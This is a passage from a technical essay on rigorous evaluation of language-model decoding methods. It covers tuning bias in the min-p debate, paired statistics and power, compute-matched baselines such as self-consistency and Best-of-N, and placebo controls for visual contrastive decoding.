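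Nguyen and colleagues also report that min-p's best scores beat greedy decoding. Their largest gain is on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, where Llama 3.2 3B scored 27.2% with greedy decoding and 32.4% with the best min-p setting. Greedy decoding has no settings to tune, but for min-p they tried ten combinations of threshold and temperature in the temperature range 0.3 to 1.5 alone. Those ten scores average 29.2%, and each has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If all ten settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score around 32.5%. Picking the best of ten scores could therefore account for most of the five-point gain.

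The original evaluation of min-p on creative writing used a judge model and about 700 prompts. Schaeffer's team found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. At temperature 1, the original table reported the higher of two available win rates for min-p (52.01%, against 50.14% at another threshold) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07%, against 50.43%). Both choices favored min-p, which is worrying, but their effect was small. Each win rate has a 95% interval of about 3.7 points either way, so none of these results could have shown a difference between the two samplers.

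The judge also compared min-p and top-p only with basic sampling at temperature 1, never with each other. Judges can have circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so results against a common opponent don't settle which of two samplers the judge would prefer. Schaeffer points out that a direct comparison would have needed no more judgements.

The highest win rate in the study was 56.5%, for min-p at temperature 1.5. In Nguyen and colleagues' full results, what appears to be the same setting with a different random seed had a win rate of 52.9%, slightly below the 53.2% they report for basic sampling at the same temperature.

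### The reply

Nguyen and colleagues responded by revising their paper, most recently in November 2025. They now report the basic sampling ratings, the higher top-p score and intervals for most of the judged settings. They still conclude that min-p consistently outperforms other samplers in quality and diversity.

Part of their defence concerns software. In the first human study, the program applied temperature after truncation, which weakens the difference between truncation rules. They ran a second study with a program that applies temperature first. They also asked for one full-length story per condition and told participants to penalise incoherent text.

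The second study found large differences at high temperatures. At temperature 3, min-p with a threshold of 0.1 scored 5.80 for quality, while top-p with p = 0.9 scored 1.23. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and it supports the narrower claim that min-p loses less quality at high temperatures. At their best settings, min-p scored 7.57, basic sampling 7.43 and top-p 7.37, with standard errors of roughly 0.25, so the study doesn't show that min-p gives better stories to someone who can choose the temperature.

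Min-p's best reported diversity score was 7.80, compared with 6.97 for top-p. Schaeffer calculated from the public data that the 7.80 should be 5.80. With that correction, min-p's best score would be 7.10, at another setting, and its lead over top-p would shrink from 0.83 points to 0.13, less than the standard error of either score. The November 2025 version still gives 7.80.

Nguyen and colleagues also defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly pick a temperature first. That comparison is fair for claims about users who want high temperatures. But on GSM8K at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p, compared with 39.4% with greedy decoding, so anyone who wanted correct answers would lower the temperature.

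Their best evidence for a wider advantage is a test that measured accuracy and diversity together, with an equal budget of 20 settings for each sampler. Min-p offered better combinations of the two than top-p. The test fits min-p's purpose, but it covered only one model and one set of mathematics problems.

### Tuning in a later sampler paper

*Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a rule that sorts the token scores, looks for a sharp drop near the top of the list, and keeps only the tokens above it. Temperature divides every score by the same number, so the drop stays in the same place and the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

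The min-k paper gave each baseline one fixed setting, taken from earlier studies and guidelines: k = 20 for top-k, p = 0.9 for top-p and a threshold of 0.1 for min-p. For min-k, it swept the main parameter from 1 to 10 on GSM8K at temperatures from 1 to 10. Accuracy stayed between about 74% and 79%. Noise could explain much of this spread, so the parameter probably matters little and the extra search probably gave min-k little advantage.

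But the baselines depend heavily on their settings at high temperatures. With Llama 3 8B at temperature 3, min-k scored 76.0% on GSM8K and min-p scored 28.8%. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with Mistral 7B at the same temperature, min-p scored 0% at its usual thresholds and 40.4% at a threshold of 0.7, slightly better than the model's greedy score. A tuned min-p baseline might therefore have avoided much of the collapse. Ding and colleagues could still argue, with support from their results, that a method that needs no retuning is more convenient.

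At temperature 1, where the default settings are more suitable, min-k scored 77.4% and top-p 76.3%, each with a standard error of about 1.2 points. In the human evaluation, raters preferred min-k in 75 of 200 pairs and a rival called top-nσ in 67, with 58 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, min-k's win rate was 52%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 58%. Ding and colleagues report that the difference wasn't significant, but their abstract lists human evaluation among the evidence that min-k consistently improves text quality.

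### Measuring the uncertainty

When two methods answer the same prompts, researchers should analyse the difference on each prompt. Suppose a baseline answers 280 of 400 questions correctly (70%) and an intervention answers 296 (74%). If they treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the four-point gain is 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10 points.

Now suppose the methods differ on only 40 questions, with the intervention alone correct on 28 and the baseline alone correct on 12. The other 360 questions give no reason to prefer either method. The paired standard error is √(40 − 16²/400)/400, or 1.6 points, and the interval runs from about 1 to 7. The gain is still 4 points, but the paired analysis shows it is unlikely to be chance. A direct win rate is already a paired measure, because the judge compares two answers to the same prompt.

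Some scores, such as AxBench's harmonic mean or a length-controlled win rate, have no simple formula for the standard error. For these, the researcher can use a bootstrap, which means drawing 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these gains form the interval. Each draw must keep both methods' answers and all the seeds for a prompt together. If many prompts come from the same template or conversation, the researcher should draw whole groups instead of single prompts.

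Bootstrapping doesn't correct for selection bias. If the team picked the best of ten settings using the same prompts, the interval will centre on a score that is already too high.

Random seeds add another source of variation, because the same model can answer the same prompt well with one seed and badly with another. Suppose the true effect of an intervention has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, and sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to each measured difference. With 400 prompts and one seed, the standard error of the average is √((0.3² + 0.4²)/400), or 2.5 points. Five seeds per prompt reduce it to 1.7, but more seeds can't bring it below 1.5, because only adding prompts reduces the error caused by variation between prompts. Counting five answers to each of 400 prompts as 2,000 independent results would understate the standard error as 1.1 points.

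The result can also depend on random choices made in producing the intervention, such as which example pairs the team collected for a steering vector or which examples it put in a few-shot prompt. Repeating the whole procedure with new examples shows how much the result changes. Reporting only the best seed or set of examples is another form of picking the best of many settings.

If a team tests several behaviours, it should correct for the number of tests. The Holm correction offers the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and detects more real effects. With m tests, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

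Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The Holm thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two results pass and the third fails. Only the first would pass under Bonferroni, and the first three would pass without correction. The correction works only if m, the number of tests, includes every test that could have been reported as a main result, even those the team left out of the paper.

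### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a team reports a 54% win rate on 400 prompts, with no ties. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/400), or 2.5 points, so the 95% interval is about 49% to 59%. The result is compatible with no effect and also with a large one. If the team had tried ten useless steering strengths with independent errors, the best of them would also be expected to win about 54% of the time.

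The team can calculate beforehand how many prompts it needs. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of prompts is about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/d², where d is the true win rate's distance from 50%. For a true win rate of 54% (d = 0.04), the team needs about 1,225 prompts. For 52%, it needs about 4,900. Ties lower the variance, so if a fifth of the comparisons are ties, the number for 54% falls to about 980. These figures don't account for errors by the judge, which need a separate correction.

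With only 400 prompts, the team would have about a 36% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54%. The observed win rate would have to reach about 55% to count as significant. If researchers publish only significant results, every published estimate from a study of this size will exaggerate the true four-point gain.

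## Comparing at equal compute

Two methods can receive the same amount of tuning and the same test prompts and still use very different amounts of compute. One answer to a school mathematics problem might take 300 tokens, while three rounds of self-criticism might take 1,600. Extra compute tends to raise scores by itself, so a method that uses more should have to beat the simplest procedure that uses the same amount.

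For questions with a definite answer, that procedure is usually self-consistency. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains why it improves with more samples. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, a majority vote over three independent samples is right 64.8% of the time, and this approaches 100% with more samples. If the chance is only 40%, a vote over three samples lowers it to 35.2%. When the model tends to be right more often than wrong, average accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off.

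### The sampling-baseline curve

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, uses this rising curve as the baseline. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the method under test and count every token it generates for each question, including plans, critiques, discarded drafts and messages between copies of the model.
2. Sample a pool of 16 independent solutions to each question from the same model.
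3. Draw N solutions at random from the pool, take the majority answer and add up the tokens. Repeat this 200 times for each of several values of N from 1 to 16, and plot average accuracy against average cost.
4. Read the accuracy on this curve at the method's own average cost, and subtract it from the method's accuracy.

One pool is enough for every method, so there is no need to run self-consistency again at each budget. A method's token count usually falls between two points on the curve, and Mirzaei joins these with a straight line. If four samples use 1,200 tokens and score 76%, and six use 1,800 and score 78%, a method that uses 1,500 tokens has to beat 77%. The true curve lies slightly above this line, which gives the method under test a small advantage.

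### What to count

The result of a comparison can depend on the unit used to measure compute. In a hypothetical example, a prompt has 200 tokens, and every answer, critique or revision has 300. One method draws seven independent samples. The other generates an answer followed by three rounds of critique and revision, which also takes seven calls, each of which includes all the earlier text.

| Unit | Seven samples | Three rounds of revision | Methods the unit favours |
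|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 2,100 | 2,100 | Those that reread a lot of text or use a reward model |
| All tokens, read and written | 3,500 | 9,800 | Those with short prompts and independent calls |
| Tokens processed, with caching | 2,300 | 2,300 | Those that build on text the model has already processed |
| Price, if reading costs a quarter as much as writing | 2,450 | 4,025 | Depends on the provider's prices |
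| Delay, in answer lengths | 1 | 7 | Those that run in parallel |

Caching means the server keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed. With caching, the two methods need about the same number of arithmetic operations, although the revision method reads and writes far more tokens in total. The delay row assumes enough hardware to generate all seven samples at once.

Wang and colleagues (2024) recommend counting all tokens, because the total reflects both price and computation. Mirzaei counts only generated tokens, which favours the methods under test, but also calculated the total for one method, in which the model reads eight of its own solutions and picks the best. With this method, the model read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain sampling. Including the tokens read increased the method's largest deficit from 14.1 points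 to 16.8.

Some papers count model calls instead. A researcher can calculate the number of calls before running anything, but a call that generates one word counts the same as one that processes a whole debate.

Arithmetic operations are the best unit when the models differ in size. Running a model with P weights takes about 2P operations per token, so a 7-billion-weight model takes roughly 14 billion. Counting operations also captures the compute used by reward models, which a count of generated tokens leaves out because reward models write no text. If a reward model is as large as the chat model, scoring a response takes about as many operations as generating it, so best-of-8 takes about as many as 16 plain samples. Researchers can't calculate operations for commercial models of unknown size, so they have to compare those by tokens or price.

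### Seven methods against repeated sampling

Mirzaei tested seven methods on Qwen2.5, a family of small open models, at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The test used 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. No method had access to the correct answers.

- Chain of thought writes out its reasoning once, with greedy decoding.
- Plan-and-Solve writes a plan before the solution.
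- Self-Refine goes through three rounds of critique and rewriting.
- Reflexion checks its answer and tries again, up to three times, if it judges the answer wrong.
- Forced Reflexion, Mirzaei's own variant, always makes the three further attempts.
- Self-picked Best-of-8 samples eight solutions and asks the same model to choose one.
- Debate has three copies of the model read each other's answers for two rounds and then vote.

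The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of self-consistency at the same number of generated tokens, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences significant after a Holm correction within each model and benchmark. Only four methods ran on the 7B model, which makes 36 comparisons.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
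| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Self-picked Best-of-8 | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

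No method was reliably better than self-consistency at equal compute, and ten of the 36 results were reliably worse. With a stricter correction across all 36 results, only the two largest deficits remain significant, at 14.1 points for self-picked Best-of-8 and 10.1 points for forced Reflexion.

Debate on the 3B model shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a result. On GSM8K, debate scored 86.7% and a single chain of thought scored 83.3%, a gain of five questions out of 150. But debate used 2,681 tokens per question, compared with 295 for the chain of thought. Self-consistency scored 89.0% with the same token use as debate, which put debate 2.3 points behind (95% interval −6.5 to +1.7). Debate may therefore be slightly better or clearly worse than self-consistency, and these results don't support attributing its small gain over a single chain of thought to the exchange of arguments.

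All 18 results are negative for Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and self-picked Best-of-8, three methods in which the model assesses or rewrites its own work. Mirzaei grouped them this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern alone is weak evidence, but a more direct test supports it. Mirzaei took the eight solutions the model had chosen from and selected the most common answer instead. With the 3B model on MATH-500, the most common answer was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the model's own choice. Voting was significantly better in all four tests with models smaller than 7B. At 7B its lead was only 1.3 to 2.0 points, which could be chance.

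The gap closed mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model departed from the majority answer on 30 of 150 questions, and the 7B model did so on 8. When the model and the majority disagreed and one of them was right, the majority was still right more often at every model size. These counts are small, so they are weak evidence of what a much larger model would do.

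Reflexion scored well at 1.5B because the model labeled its first answer correct on all 300 questions and never tried again. Reflexion was therefore almost the same as a single chain of thought and used almost the same amount of compute. When a method's extra work depends on the model's own assessment, researchers should report how often that work happens.

The study could reliably detect only differences of at least about five or six points, so smaller benefits remain possible. Mirzaei ran the sampling methods only once, and the intervals leave out the variation between runs. Mirzaei also fixed each method's settings in advance, so a tuned version might do better.

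The limit of 1,024 tokens per call also affected MATH-500, where it cut off at least 10% of the answers from methods that write only one solution. These answers counted as wrong. Voting methods lost less than 1% because some of their samples finished. At 7B, every method and every baseline sample produced a readable answer on 109 of the 150 questions. On those questions, self-picked Best-of-8 went from 2.4 points below the baseline to 2.7 points above it, a lead that was significant before correction for multiple tests. This shows that the token limit accounts for some of sampling's advantage, although the subset isn't automatically the fairer test because it leaves out many of the longer and harder problems.

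These results also come from small models on mathematics problems. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where a critique can improve an answer in many ways. In mathematics, changing a correct final answer can only make it wrong.

### Other cost-matched studies

Wang and colleagues had already made this comparison in 2024 with larger models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They allowed each method up to 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question and found that self-consistency usually did best. They reported no confidence intervals, so Mirzaei repeated the test.

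The debate experiment helps explain the result. It used six copies of the model, whose first answers are six independent samples, so debate and self-consistency are identical up to that point. In later rounds the copies read each other's answers, the answers became less varied, and accuracy rose more slowly than with new independent samples. Each round also used more tokens than the last because the copies had more text to read.

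In one clear exception, Tree of Thoughts, which explores several partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones, beat self-consistency by a wide margin when GPT-4 played Game of 24, a number puzzle. With GPT-3.5, self-consistency did better. Wang and colleagues concluded that Tree of Thoughts needs a strong model, which is a reason not to assume Mirzaei's results hold for the strongest current models without testing them.

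Verification can also become worthwhile at a higher compute budget. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) studies generative verifiers, which write out a check of each solution before giving a verdict. The paper measures compute as S(1 + λV), where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With 32 checks, each twice as long as a solution, each solution takes as much compute as 65 unchecked ones.

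The verifier looked efficient when the methods were compared at the same number of solutions. With Llama 3.1 8B on 128 competition problems, it matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. But when the compute used for checking was included, it needed eight times as much compute to match self-consistency. With 128 times as much, it beat the best self-consistency score by 3.8%, which is only about five problems if the figure means percentage points. The ranking therefore depends on the compute budget, which a comparison at a single budget would miss.

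Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are harder to compare at equal compute. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain with several shorter ones at the same nominal token budget in total. At 24,000 thinking tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 20 of 30 competition problems with one chain, 19 with a vote over three chains, and 24 when it wrote three answers and then combined them in a fourth call. A difference of four problems out of 30 could easily be chance. The budgets were also minimums, since the researchers made the model continue if it stopped early but didn't stop it at the limit. Matching the number of tokens actually generated would have been fairer.

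In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) measured compute in arithmetic operations. Their method, QAlign, starts with one response, picks a random position in it and regenerates everything after that point. It accepts the new version with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × L_old/L_new), where r is the reward, L is the length and β controls how strongly reward matters. If β = 1 and the new version has the same length but a reward one point lower, QAlign accepts it 37% of the time. After many steps, it takes a majority vote over the collected versions.

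Faria and Smith plotted error against operations for an 8-billion-weight model on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following. QAlign kept improving as the budget grew, while Best-of-N eventually got worse because a large N favours responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. At 1,024 samples, average accuracy was 67.1% for QAlign, 62.3% for an ordinary majority vote and 53.5% for Best-of-N. Comparing the methods at the same number of samples puts QAlign at a disadvantage, because it regenerates only half a response per step on average and so needs about half as many operations for generation.

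### Best-of-N as the baseline for open-ended answers

Majority voting doesn't work for requests for advice, because two good replies will rarely be identical. Best-of-N is the natural replacement when the method under test already uses a reward model, because the baseline can use the same one. The researcher chooses N so that generating and scoring N responses takes as much compute as the method, then has the judge compare the highest-scoring response directly with the method's output.

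Best-of-N can reach a high win rate against a single sample. Suppose the reward model and the judge rank responses identically, with no ties. Best-of-4 selects the best of four responses, and the judge compares it with a fifth. All five come from the same distribution, so each has a one-in-five chance of being the best. The selected response loses only if the fifth is the best, so it wins 80% of the time. The same argument gives a win rate of N/(N + 1) for any N.

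Integration gives the same result. Let u be the share of the model's responses that score below a given response. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has density N·u^(N−1), which follows from a formula that Faria and Smith derive. A response at u beats a fresh sample with probability u. The win rate is therefore the integral of N·u^N from 0 to 1, which is N/(N + 1).

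| N | Win rate over one fresh sample, with perfect agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 16 | 94% |

These are upper limits for Best-of-N against a sample drawn with the same settings. A real judge will sometimes disagree with the reward model. If their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, Best-of-4 wins only about 65% of the time. A new method that uses as much compute as four scored samples and wins 65% of the time against one sample may therefore be no better than Best-of-4.

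The choice is harder for self-revision and other methods that don't use a reward model, because Best-of-N would have information that the method lacks. The model could pick among its own samples, although Mirzaei's results suggest that small models do this badly. For free-text answers, Faria and Smith chose the response that shares the most wording, on average, with the other samples. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, this scored 72.6% with 1,024 samples, while Best-of-N scored 59.3%. A researcher could include both baselines with little extra compute, because they can use the same samples.

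### The cost of reward-guided decoding

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) introduced an early form of reward-guided decoding for alignment. At each step, a reward model scores the k most likely next tokens (k = 10 in the main experiment).

ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, as measured by the same reward model that guided it. GPT-4 rated its responses as equal to or better than greedy decoding's on 64.3% of 300 prompts. Against top-k sampling, the figure was 54.3%. Both percentages count ties as wins, so ARGS may have no advantage over top-k sampling. Neither baseline used as much computation as ARGS.

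Khanov and colleagues count the compute for each ARGS token as one step of the language model plus k steps of the reward model. In their main experiment, k was 10 and both models had 7 billion weights, so each token took 11 equal steps. Best-of-N takes two steps per token of each sample, one to generate it and one to score it. For answers of the same length, ARGS therefore uses as much compute as 11/2 = 5.5 samples, so the fair baseline is Best-of-5 or Best-of-6.

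This calculation assumes that both models cache the text they have processed. Without caching, the reward model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for each of the ten candidates at every step. With a 100-token prompt and a 128-token answer, the same number of operations would be enough to generate several hundred samples.

Guidance needs less compute with a smaller reward model. If the reward model is ρ times the size of the language model, Best-of-N uses the same compute as guidance when N is (1 + kρ)/(1 + ρ). Khanov and colleagues also tested a 2.7-billion-weight model with reward models of 125 and 350 million weights. With the larger one, ρ is about 0.13 and the fair baseline is Best-of-2. They report that guidance took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding and raised the reward by 6.8%, but their main comparisons don't include Best-of-N for any N.

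Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, did include it. They also identified a problem with ARGS, which scores unfinished responses using a reward model trained only on complete ones. They proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry training leaves the scores for unfinished responses unconstrained. A response could receive a reward of zero at every step until its last token, so the reward would give no guidance before then. In a small check with human raters, the reward model's judgments matched the raters' on 80% of complete summaries but on only 43% to 50% of partial ones.

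Their own method, PARGS, trains the reward model on partial responses as well. It assumes that the beginning of a preferred response is better than the beginning of a rejected one. They compared it with Best-of-10 on summaries of Reddit posts, helpful and harmless dialogue, and general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. Best-of-10 had the higher reward on dialogue and UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 preferred it on both. On summaries, PARGS had a small but statistically significant lead.

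The methods used very different amounts of compute. Rashid and colleagues calculate that PARGS adds 4.3 times the base model's compute on summaries and 0.47 times on dialogue, where the reward model is about 20 times smaller than the language model. They estimate that Best-of-10 adds nine times the base model's compute on both tasks, but this leaves out its reward-model calls. The table uses their figures to calculate the N at which Best-of-N matches PARGS in compute. For UltraFeedback, the calculation uses the sizes of the two models.

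| Task | Reward, one sample | Reward, PARGS | Reward, Best-of-10 | N that matches PARGS's cost | Estimated reward at that N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | −0.11 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Dialogue | −1.42 | −0.88 | 0.17 | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.18 | 0.21 | 1.15 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The last column is a rough estimate, because Rashid and colleagues didn't test smaller values of N. It assumes that the rewards for each prompt are normally distributed, so the best of 10 samples lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average. On dialogue, this gives a standard deviation of (0.17 + 1.42)/1.54, or about 1.03, which we can use to estimate the reward for any other N.

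By this estimate, PARGS is well ahead of Best-of-N at equal compute on summaries, where it also beat a version of Best-of-N that used more than twice as many operations. On the other two tasks, the differences are too small to show which method is better, given standard errors of 0.1 to 0.2 in the measured rewards. The higher rewards for Best-of-10 show that more computation helped, but not that selecting complete responses uses it more efficiently.

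More recently, *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also compared several guided methods without matching their compute. It trained a value function, which predicts the final reward of an unfinished response, and compared the methods at the same KL divergence, which measures how far guidance moves the model's token probabilities from their original values. The main results report the operations needed for training but not for generation, and they don't include Best-of-N.

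One of the search procedures in Liu and colleagues' paper keeps B partial responses and generates B continuations of each at every step. With B = 4, it generates 16 blocks of text for every block in the final answer, as much as Best-of-16. The paper's comparisons between guided methods that use this search are fairer than its comparison with the unguided model. The reported win rate of 77.5% over the base model would be more informative next to a Best-of-N result that used the same compute.

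### When equal compute is the wrong rule

Equal compute is a poor rule when users are waiting for the answer. Independent samples can run at the same time, but QAlign steps must run one after another. If a full response takes three seconds, 1,024 QAlign steps take about 26 minutes, while 1,024 parallel samples take about three seconds with enough hardware. For a live chat, researchers should fix the delay and the available hardware, then let each method run as many samples or steps as it can within those limits.

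Guided decoding can also reduce the wait before a user sees any text. ARGS finalises each token before choosing the next, so an application can show the text as it is generated. Best-of-N can't show anything until it has generated and scored all its samples. A user who can start reading immediately may prefer a guided answer even if Best-of-N gives a slightly better one for the same number of operations.

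Training also complicates the comparison, because developers can spread its computation over many prompts. Faria and Smith compared QAlign with a model fine-tuned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses directly. They left out the computation for this training, which they estimate at 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. For a 300-token answer, 1,024 QAlign steps with an 8-billion-weight model and a reward model of the same size take about 4.9 × 10¹⁵ operations, so QAlign would use as much computation as the training after roughly 3,600 prompts. A developer with millions of users would do better to fine-tune if single answers from the tuned model were good enough, but someone with a few hundred difficult prompts might not.

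When the user needs a certain level of accuracy and cares less about the compute budget, the researcher can compare how much compute each method needs to reach that level. On Game of 24, self-consistency with GPT-4 levelled off far below Tree of Thoughts, so no number of extra samples would have matched it. Comparing the two at the same small budget would have hidden the main advantage of Tree of Thoughts, which uses more compute.

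## Removing the mechanism to see whether the gain remains

A method can beat a good prompt, a well-tuned alternative and repeated sampling for reasons its designers didn't intend. A placebo control checks for this by replacing the component thought to produce the gain with something uninformative and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. Some of the most thorough tests of this kind are of contrastive decoding for models that take both images and text.

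### Contrastive decoding for images

These models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. A common explanation is that the model relies on learned associations, for example mentioning a refrigerator because most kitchens have one. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) tries to subtract the effect of these associations. It runs the model on the original image and on a copy covered in random noise, on the theory that the model can rely only on these associations when the image is obscured. The usual contrastive formula is (1 + α)z − αz*, where z is a token's score with the clear image, z* is its score with the noisy one, and α is usually 1.

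Suppose a model is asked whether an object is in an image, and it scores "Yes" at 2.0 and "No" at 2.5 with the clear image, and at 0.5 and 2.2 with the noisy one. Doubling the clear-image scores and subtracting the noisy ones gives 3.5 and 2.8, so the answer changes to "Yes". *CONCOR* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) points out that the subtraction helps only if the noise lowers the correct token's score more than its rival's. Here the noise lowers "Yes" more, so the new answer is right only if the object is there.

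Two related methods produce the worse run in other ways. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that get little attention from the model. Because subtraction can give absurd tokens high scores, all three methods also drop tokens whose original probability is below β times that of the top token, usually with β = 0.1. This plausibility constraint is the same as the min-p rule.

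### Gains from answering "Yes" more often

The usual test is POPE, which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "Yes" for half of them. The other half ask about objects that are not in the image. One subset picks these objects at random, another uses common objects, and the adversarial subset uses objects that often appear alongside those in the image.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, with greedy decoding. On random questions about images from the COCO collection, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%, and the share of "Yes" answers rose from 39.2% to 46.4%. On adversarial questions about images from the GQA collection, the model already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

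Half the correct answers are "Yes", so the hallucination rate (the share of absent objects that the model reports as present) equals the "Yes" rate minus accuracy plus 50 points. On the COCO questions, VCD raised this rate from 2.1% to 7.8%, nearly quadrupling the error it was meant to reduce. Accuracy still improved because the model recognised 85.0% of the objects that were present, up from 76.3%.

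The noisy run explains the shift. With noisy images, the model answered "Yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions, probably because it could no longer make out the objects. Subtracting this run, which mostly answers "No", makes the model more likely to answer "Yes".

Yin and colleagues then tried two placebos that push the model towards "Yes" without any contrast. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other answers "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The table shows changes in accuracy on COCO images, in percentage points.

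| Method | LLaVA 7B, random | LLaVA 13B, random | Qwen-VL, random | LLaVA 7B, adversarial | LLaVA 13B, adversarial | Qwen-VL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1.8 | −1.7 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | +0.5 | +3.5 | +1.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| "Yes" when it is close | +2.5 | +3.3 | +2.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

Neither placebo gives the model any new information about the image, but both produce gains similar to VCD's. Yin and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves as the answers approach an even split between "Yes" and "No". Some of their other results don't fit this account. On random GQA questions, VCD raised the 13B model's share of "Yes" answers from 45.1% to 49.7%, but accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.1%. This is possible because an even split can still include many errors in both directions.

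The method can also push answers towards "No". *3D-VCD* (2026) applies it to models of three-dimensional scenes and reports that "Yes" answers fell from 99.81% to 75.15% on one subset while accuracy rose. When a model answers "Yes" to almost everything, any push towards "No" is likely to raise accuracy, so the suitable placebo is a prompt or constant that favours "No".

Even how researchers read the answer can change the balance of yes and no answers. LLaVA's vocabulary has separate tokens for "yes" and "Yes", each with and without a leading space. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) compared the scores of two lower-case tokens that the model never produced in 9,000 answers. This method gave a "Yes" rate of 76.0% on adversarial questions, while using the tokens the model actually produced gave 45.2%. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1 with the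 first method and 82.2 with the second.

That difference of 6.1 points is larger than the adversarial gain reported in five of the six papers Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed, none of which states how the answers were read. It doesn't show that those gains are wrong, because answers from a paper's baseline and its method may have been read the same way. Jayakumar and Thilak also ran a compressed version of the model, so their scores aren't directly comparable with published ones.

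### The constraint without the contrast

Many papers on contrastive decoding sample their answers, so the plausibility constraint has a large effect. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model is asked whether an image contains a cell phone. It gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2%, and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding is therefore always right, while sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.088/0.912, or 0.096, which is below the threshold of β = 0.1. The constraint therefore removes "Yes", and sampling is also right every time.

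With β = 0.1 and only two possible answers, the constraint removes the less likely answer when its probability is below 1/11 (about 9.1%) and otherwise has no effect. It therefore turns sampling into greedy decoding only on questions where the model is already confident.

Yin and colleagues tested the constraint alone, with no second run and no subtraction. These are their accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent.

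| Decoding | COCO, random | COCO, adversarial | GQA, random | GQA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 75.1 |
| Sampling with the constraint | 85.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 76.3 |
| Sampling with VCD and the constraint | 87.8 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 76.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 80.9 |

They write that the constraint accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain. This is true of the adversarial questions, but on the random ones the constraint accounts for only about half the gain. The comparison with greedy decoding matters more to a user. Greedy decoding beat sampled VCD by 2.5 to 4.5 points on three of the four subsets, and it runs the model only once per token.

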